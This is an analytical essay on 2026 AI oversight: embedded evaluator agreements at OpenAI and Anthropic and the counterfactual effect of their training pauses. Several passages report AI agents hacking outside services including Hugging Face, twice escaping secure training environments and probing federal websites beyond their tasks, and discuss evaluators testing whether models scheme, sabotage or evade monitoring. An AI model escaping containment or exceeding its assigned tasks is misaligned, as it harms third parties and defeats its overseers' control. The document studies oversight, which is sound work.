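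OpenAI published its own expectations for assessors on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception. Developers would get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions. The programme is serious, but assessors would start from claims that the company chose to make.

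### The White House accord

OpenAI later measured its programme against the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of 29 September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia at the meeting. Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI.

The accord has no legal force, but the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, questioned the idea of a "morally binding" accord and argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

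The accord seems to commit signatories to less than the two companies had already promised. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably meet that pledge by hiring an auditor who visited for a few weeks and read the documents the company provided. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps", which is true of outside checking in general but not of giving evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

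### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

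Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent evaluator. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose models its clients use.

The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes much closer to Amodei's promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that quotes the announcement, gives the fullest account of the terms. The evaluators can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment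 teams, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

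METR had already done something like this from outside. In March it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic had removed five passages from the report, and the review gave readers who could not see them a second opinion. METR (2026) found that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It also corrected the label on one passage, which had been removed as "intellectual property" but was only commercially sensitive.

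The value of that opinion depends on METR's independence, which is the main thing Gyges questions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a programme at RAND, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR had only about 35 employees, so the team at Anthropic would be about a sixth of its staff.

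These ties are a good reason to discount METR's praise of Anthropic, but they make its criticism more believable. On 5 November, METR published a review of Anthropic's account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. The review made some people in the field worry about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, and led to calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could have written a more reassuring review.

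Using several evaluators with different ties would help too. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Elon Musk suggested in September that developers should test each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would also have reason to exaggerate faults and learn each other's secrets.

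### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The table compares their assignments with METR's at Anthropic.

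| Evaluator and host | Team or length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six people, ongoing | risks, incidents and safety practices | its own assessments, with redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
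| METR at OpenAI | one training run in the first phase | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks from early December | how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | one report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | a team of interpretability researchers | the inner workings of models during training | some findings as work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

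OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of how well the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many records of earlier training runs, and safety-case documents. They may ask for more, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

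OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

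Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the arrangement with Goodfire closer to ordinary contract work, though he still welcomes the extra help. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may find it harder to assess a possible buyer impartially.

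### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that the programme is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo Research's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This may discourage employees from reporting problems.

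Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety employees, and all three said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September post "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may have a grievance as a former employee, but he also knows what useful access to OpenAI looks like.

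The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Transluce, a participant, which wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had no obvious reason to belittle its own project. Six weeks is also well short of the "ongoing" access that Anthropic had promised and Altman had said OpenAI would match.

OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's promise. The claim about the accord is plausible, but OpenAI had made the stronger promise 17 days before the accord existed, and signing a weaker one did not cancel it. Readers should check a company's conduct against its stronger promise even when the company cites only a weaker one.

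OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company has good reason to start small, because every outsider with broad access could leak or steal a valuable model. That reason would have applied equally on 12 September, when Altman made the promise without any such qualification.

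The programme is clearly progress, however, compared with OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its older contracts. Under those contracts, assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and whatever they learned from using an unreleased model was OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all assessors, but never made payment depend on the results. Apollo Research can now publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because it dislikes a finding.

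Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners for valuable work, but concludes that it has not met Altman's commitment. Both judgements are right, though OpenAI can still meet the commitment. It has agreed with Transluce that a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, should follow in early 2027. If that happens, the autumn programme will look like a cautious start, but if OpenAI lets the plan lapse, Korbak's interpretation will be much harder to dispute.

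### Terms that decide what an evaluator can prove

The word "independent" in a press release is much less informative than four terms of the contract.

The example of the ten checks shows how much it matters who picks the questions. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the agreed access. Apollo Research has four claims to test, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards. Transluce begins with tests that OpenAI selected. A careless company could steer all three away from its worst problem, although Transluce's right to publish requests the company refuses would make this riskier.

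Both Anthropic and OpenAI can end their outside evaluators' work. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could change its mind. OpenAI can decline to renew its assessors' contracts, which last six weeks or four months. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has a reason to be gentle. So far OpenAI has tolerated criticism. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that three weeks of testing had uncovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI still agreed in principle to the second monitoring assessment. A law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed in November, would protect critics better than relying on companies to tolerate criticism.

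**Can the evaluator publish bad findings?** Suppose an assessment would find a serious fault at 10 percent of careful companies and 60 percent of careless ones, and half of all assessments never lead to a public report for innocent reasons such as delays. An observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a company is careful. If companies can quietly block bad reports, the observer should lower that to 41 percent when no report appears. If the evaluator can announce that the company blocked a report, the chance falls to 14 percent. So it helps if evaluators have the right to describe what a company has withheld, even when the details stay secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

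By this standard, the worst clause in the announced agreements is the one that stops Transluce from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those models are usually the newest, and the public has no other way to learn about them. The board committee will see the results, but it is part of the company being assessed. METR accepted a similar limit earlier in the year, when several developers gave it access to their best internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

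An evaluator can study a model to establish that it deceives its users, but needs to see a company's plans to establish that the company has slowed down. The evaluator has to know when the company had intended to start its next training run, how many chips it had set aside, and what it did with them instead. OpenAI's assessors may receive versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. These help in finding misbehaviour, but they would not reveal that the company had brought forward its next run.

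Developers count their training plans among their most closely guarded secrets, but an evaluator would not have to publish them. It could report that a run started seven weeks later than scheduled without naming the model or its size. It would need to have seen the schedule before the company announced the delay, because a company that wanted credit for restraint could write a new schedule with an earlier start date. METR's team had been gaining access to Anthropic for more than six weeks when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. If the team saw the training plans during that time, it could tell the public whether Anthropic had postponed anything.

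## The training pauses of 2026 and whether the pace changed

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and Anthropic postponed one large training run. These are among the most concrete acts of restraint by AI developers, but the length of a stop is a poor measure of how much it slows a company down. A six-week delay sets a company back by less than six weeks if the run would have started two weeks late anyway, or if the chips did useful work in the meantime. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the decision to hold back.

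The companies stopped different stages of training. Anthropic postponed pretraining, in which a new model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, which comes later.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It first stopped all research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each one before letting it resume. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but did not say when the run should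 have started or when it would go ahead.

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down Astra. The model had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI had said on 7 August that its hacking ability might be critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

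The attack forced OpenAI to do much of this. Its test environment had failed to contain its agents, and any company in that position would have stopped to fix the fault, whatever it thought about the pace of AI. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run is better evidence of caution, because it wrote that it wanted more evidence of alignment, as well as better security, before proceeding. The slowdown on Astra is a rare case of an if-then commitment taking effect, but it is hard to say how much the written rule added, because OpenAI was tightening security for all its frontier research at the time.

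OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. The cost depends partly on how the company used its chips during the pause. Suppose the suspended work would have used 30 percent of OpenAI's research chips, and the company gave two thirds of those chips to experiments planned for September. Only 10 percent of its chips would then have been idle, and it would have started September with some of that month's work done.

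The pause had no clear effect on Astra's release either. The model was out by early September, about a month after OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* mentions the launch in its report on a warning that month from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Astra may have come out weeks later than planned or on schedule, and outsiders would need to know OpenAI's pre-August release date to tell which.

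One of the new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning that involves tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. If running the model accounts for half of the computing in a training run, monitoring adds 10 percent to the total. Without spare chips, a 100-day run would then take 110 days, and OpenAI would lose ten days in every similar run for as long as it kept monitoring.

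### Eleven days in September

Despite the August repairs, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure environment again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October.

*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, linked the pause to other incidents. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond what they were asked to do. The pause had begun five days before the disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have caused it, although OpenAI may have known about the incidents earlier.

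OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had by then been running again for three weeks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day as the announcement, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences.

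The stop began eight days after Sam Altman agreed publicly that developers needed to pace the frontier, but OpenAI would probably have stopped some of its training after the second escape even if he had never made that statement. It had already done so in August, after the first escape and before he spoke. His statement may have made the later stop longer, since a company that has just endorsed caution would be embarrassed to restart after two days and fail again.

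The second escape also showed that the two-week pause in August was too short even for the narrow purpose of containing the agents. OpenAI had ended it believing, wrongly, that its defences were good enough, and critics can reasonably suspect that commercial pressure shortened it. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the company found the new fault within weeks, disclosed it and stopped again, as a company that takes its own rules seriously should.

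### What Anthropic postponed

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of Dario Amodei's announcement. Anthropic had decided that its alignment and security work was not yet good enough for it to train the next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

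The announcement does not specify the exact length of the delay. Six weeks before 1 January is 20 November, so if the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November or later. A run planned for 1 November would be almost nine weeks late if it started on 1 January, and 13 weeks late if it started at the end of the month. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

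*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Suppose the delay is 42 days, but unfinished code or faulty hardware would have held up the run for 10 days anyway, and research during the delay finds improvements that save 8 days later. The pause would then set Anthropic back 24 days, a little over half the announced figure.

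Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American developers are. How far the delay sets Anthropic back depends on what its rivals are doing, and OpenAI had just had two stops of its own. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest competitor, although it still lost time relative to Google and Chinese developers. That makes the delay a weaker signal of sincerity than it would have been in a year when OpenAI had not been slowed. But it also makes the delay more useful to anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down, because two leading developers lost time within a few months of each other.

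Better security has commercial value too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count does not measure how serious the issues were. Some of this work protects the public, since thieves could misuse a stolen model. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would eventually have had to do part of it anyway.

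Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Here, it is hardest to rule out that circumstances forced the delay. A shortage of chips or an unfinished data centre would also have delayed the run until January, and Anthropic could have used those weeks for security work and described that work truthfully.

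Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model pending more tests. Eadicicco describes the release pause as still in force, whereas Rojas describes it in the past tense. Anthropic withdrew none of its existing models. It had never announced a name or launch date for the next one, so the pause did not change any public release date.

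### A pause or a normal gap between models

After pretraining a large model, developers spend weeks or months on reinforcement learning and testing, and they can use their chips for that work before starting the next pretraining run. One of StanislavKrym's readers, writing as Archimedes, therefore asked whether Anthropic was "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining its next models and would now spend the time and computing on the later stages "as part of a natural cycle rather than a meaningful pause".

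The timing is consistent with this suspicion, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, within weeks of when it says the next run should have begun. But the timing is equally consistent with Amodei's account, because a careful company would also choose the gap between two models to raise its standards.

Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using it as cover for racing ahead. The strength of this reply depends on how many people know the truth. If 500 employees know the training schedule, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing a lie about it, the chance that at least one will is 92 percent. If only 20 people know, it is about 10 percent. A large pretraining run involves many engineers, so the higher figure is probably more realistic for a plain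 lie about the date. Exposure also takes time, so the silence of Anthropic's staff in the first week of December is weak evidence that the claim was true.

Whistleblowers are less of a threat to a statement that is true but flattering to the company. In Archimedes' scenario, Anthropic may well have scheduled the run for November, then moved it and lost little because the chips had other work to do. No employee could accuse Amodei of lying about that. The statement would mislead readers only about how much Anthropic lost by delaying, and few employees would risk their careers to correct that impression.

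### Fourteen days before a new model can help

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, meaning self-improvement without human intervention or understanding.

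Amodei wants the law to require a much longer waiting period than Anthropic's own, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The Straits Times took the gap as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic to keep up with its competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

A 14-day wait will set Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If research moved at 1 unit a day without AI, 1.6 with the previous model and 2 with the new one, the researchers would make 22.4 units of progress in 14 days instead of 28. They could make up the missing 5.6 units in less than three days with the new model. On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would set them back 12 days, and a 90-day wait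 18.

How much the rule slows Anthropic also depends on what the company would have done without it. If it would have spent ten days testing a new model before letting researchers use it, the rule adds only four days. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities, and much ordinary engineering serves both capabilities and safety.

One argument in favour of the rule is that it slows research more as the danger grows. If a new model made research twice as fast as the previous one did, a developer that waited 14 days would lose seven days of progress. If the previous model contributed almost nothing by comparison, the loss would approach the full 14 days. The waiting period therefore slows research least when each model is only slightly better than the last, which is also when Amodei has least to fear from self-improvement.

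In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, the waits would gain humanity 84 days in total. He generously assumes that no progress happens while Anthropic waits. If each generation were delayed by only about three days, as in the example above, the total would be 17 days.

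Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's reluctance with the example of someone who sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 percent if somebody else does. That person will think that stopping alone is a bad bet. This is a coherent reason not to stop, but it does little to justify waiting 14 days instead of 60. On the assumptions above, the longer wait would set Anthropic back about nine more days per generation, which is hardly enough to give a careless rival the lead. Anthropic may expect its next models to speed up research far more than those assumptions allow, in which case a longer wait would set it back much further.

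### Moving people as well as dates

Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Of the measures, this one is the hardest to reverse quickly and has had the least attention. In the preceding months, the company had already moved dozens of people from the same teams to alignment and security work indefinitely.

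An engineer who is securing model weights cannot spend the same hours making the next model more capable. The reassigned staff know what they worked on before, so if a company had only changed their titles, more than 100 people could reveal it. If the reassignments last a year, they could slow Anthropic for much longer than the six weeks.

The number of people moved would be more informative alongside the size of the teams they left. Losing 100 people would be a serious sacrifice for a group of 400, but much less of one for a group of 2,000. Anthropic may also replace them with new recruits or have Claude do more of the work. Moving pretraining staff is also a smaller sacrifice than usual while pretraining is on hold, so where those people are working in the summer of 2027 will be more informative.

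### What outsiders know about each stop

The table sets the three decisions side by side. None of them has a verified effect on a release date.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | reinforcement learning on the newest models, and the largest planned run | training of the latest models | the start of pretraining for the next model |
| Announced length | two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days | at least six weeks |
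| Was there an incident? | yes, the Hugging Face attack | yes, a second escape | none, according to Amodei |
| What the chips could do meanwhile | smaller runs, other research, serving customers | not known | smaller research, and later stages of training for other models |
| Effect on a release date | unknown; Astra was out by early September | unknown | unknown; Anthropic had announced no date |
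| Who could check the planned schedule | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's staff | Anthropic's staff, and METR if it saw the training plans |

The causes of OpenAI's pauses are clearer than those of Anthropic's delay, but they also left OpenAI less choice about whether to pause. Anthropic's delay looks more voluntary, though outsiders know less about what would have happened without it. OpenAI had not yet announced its agreements with embedded evaluators during either of its pauses, so the public has only the company's own account of what happened.

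### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei published his essay. If investors had thought the delay would badly damage the company, the price should have fallen. Sceptics could argue that the delay raised the share price. It would then fail Spence's condition, because a company with no interest in safety would also delay for an 8 percent gain.

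A single morning's trading can't support either conclusion. Within about a week of their first trade, the shares had fallen by more than a quarter, to below the offer price of $83. An 8 percent rise is small by comparison. It implies a previous closing price of about $91.50, so the shares had already recovered to about 10 percent above the offer price before the essay could have had any effect.

Even if the essay caused the rise, investors could have been reacting to any of several pieces of news in it. They may have liked the security improvements or expected Amodei's proposed law to burden Anthropic's competitors. Some may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, and others may not have believed it would slow the company at all. Separating these explanations would require at least a comparison with other technology shares that morning, and probably several similar announcements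 on different days.

The market's reaction is also a poor measure of how much the pace changed. It reflects how investors expect the delay to affect Anthropic's profits, which may have little to do with how long the delay holds back the next model.

### The industry since September

Developers kept releasing new models after the executives called for a slower pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, before the two models of 9 November. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google also kept up frequent updates. But these releases mostly reflect decisions made before the summer, because a model released in October has usually been in training for months. If developers slowed their training in the autumn, the gap in releases would appear in 2027.

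Measurements of ability are somewhat better. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR also calculated from OpenAI's records that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

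These figures show that AI progress did not slow to a crawl in 2026. They don't show that the pauses had no effect, because progress might have been faster without them. For the same reason, no measurement of the actual pace could contradict Altman's remark in September that progress should be slower than it could be.

The effects to look for are also small. At METR's rate of doubling, if the whole industry lost six weeks, a model would manage tasks of 20 hours instead of 26. An 11-day loss would make a difference of about 7 percent, which the choice of test tasks could easily hide. A delay at one company might not affect the figure at all, because the best model at any moment may belong to another.

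Pretraining loss is an even worse guide to these pauses. In August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so even a perfect record of its pretraining loss could show no sign of that pause. Anthropic did postpone pretraining, but METR used OpenAI's records. The acceleration also began early in the year, months before any of the pauses, and a trend that covers most of 2026 can hide a slowdown in the autumn.

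Comparing the companies that paused with those that didn't wouldn't reliably show whether the pauses slowed progress. If OpenAI's models improved more slowly than Google's after September, the pauses might be the reason, but there are so few frontier developers that one unusually good or bad model would swamp the comparison. The companies also react to each other. If Google sped up because OpenAI had stopped, the difference between them would exaggerate how much OpenAI had slowed down. If Google took the chance to slow down too, the difference would shrink even though the industry as a whole had lost more time.

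### Disclosures that would help

Most of the information needed to estimate what would have happened without a pause is available only to the companies. Even if METR saw Anthropic's training schedule in advance, it would need to know how late such runs usually start. If the last five large runs had started an average of three weeks late, for example, a six-week delay would suggest about three weeks of deliberate restraint.

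A record of how the company used its chips would answer Archimedes. It could simply list the share of computing that went to pretraining, reinforcement learning, safety research and customers, and the share that sat idle, for each week from a month before the pause to a month after it. If pretraining fell by 20 percentage points and reinforcement learning rose by 20, the company changed the order of its work. If the freed computing went to safety research or sat idle, the company gave something up. A jump in computing for pretraining after the pause would suggest that it was catching up. An auditor could check these percentages without publishing the number of chips, which rivals would like to know.

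The effect of the waiting period is easier to measure because Anthropic will repeat the wait with each frontier model. The company could record how quickly its research teams work during the 14 days and in the two weeks after. If the teams work 25 percent faster once they have the new model, as in the example, outsiders could calculate that the wait delayed the research by about three days. On those numbers, the wait would have to last about 150 days to delay it by a month.

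OpenAI could still publish the planned and actual start dates of the run it put on hold in August, and the release date it had in mind for Astra before the attack. This would give away little, because Astra is already out. Dates published afterward are less convincing than a schedule an evaluator saw beforehand, but emails and internal calendars from July would be hard to rewrite without anyone noticing.

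Anthropic's next decision is due in January. Amodei has made the start of training depend on whether he is satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security, so outsiders will learn little from the date unless Anthropic also publishes the standard it applied and lets METR comment on whether the company met it. A second delay would be more informative than the first, because by then the natural gap between models would be closing and chips set aside for pretraining would be harder to use for other work.
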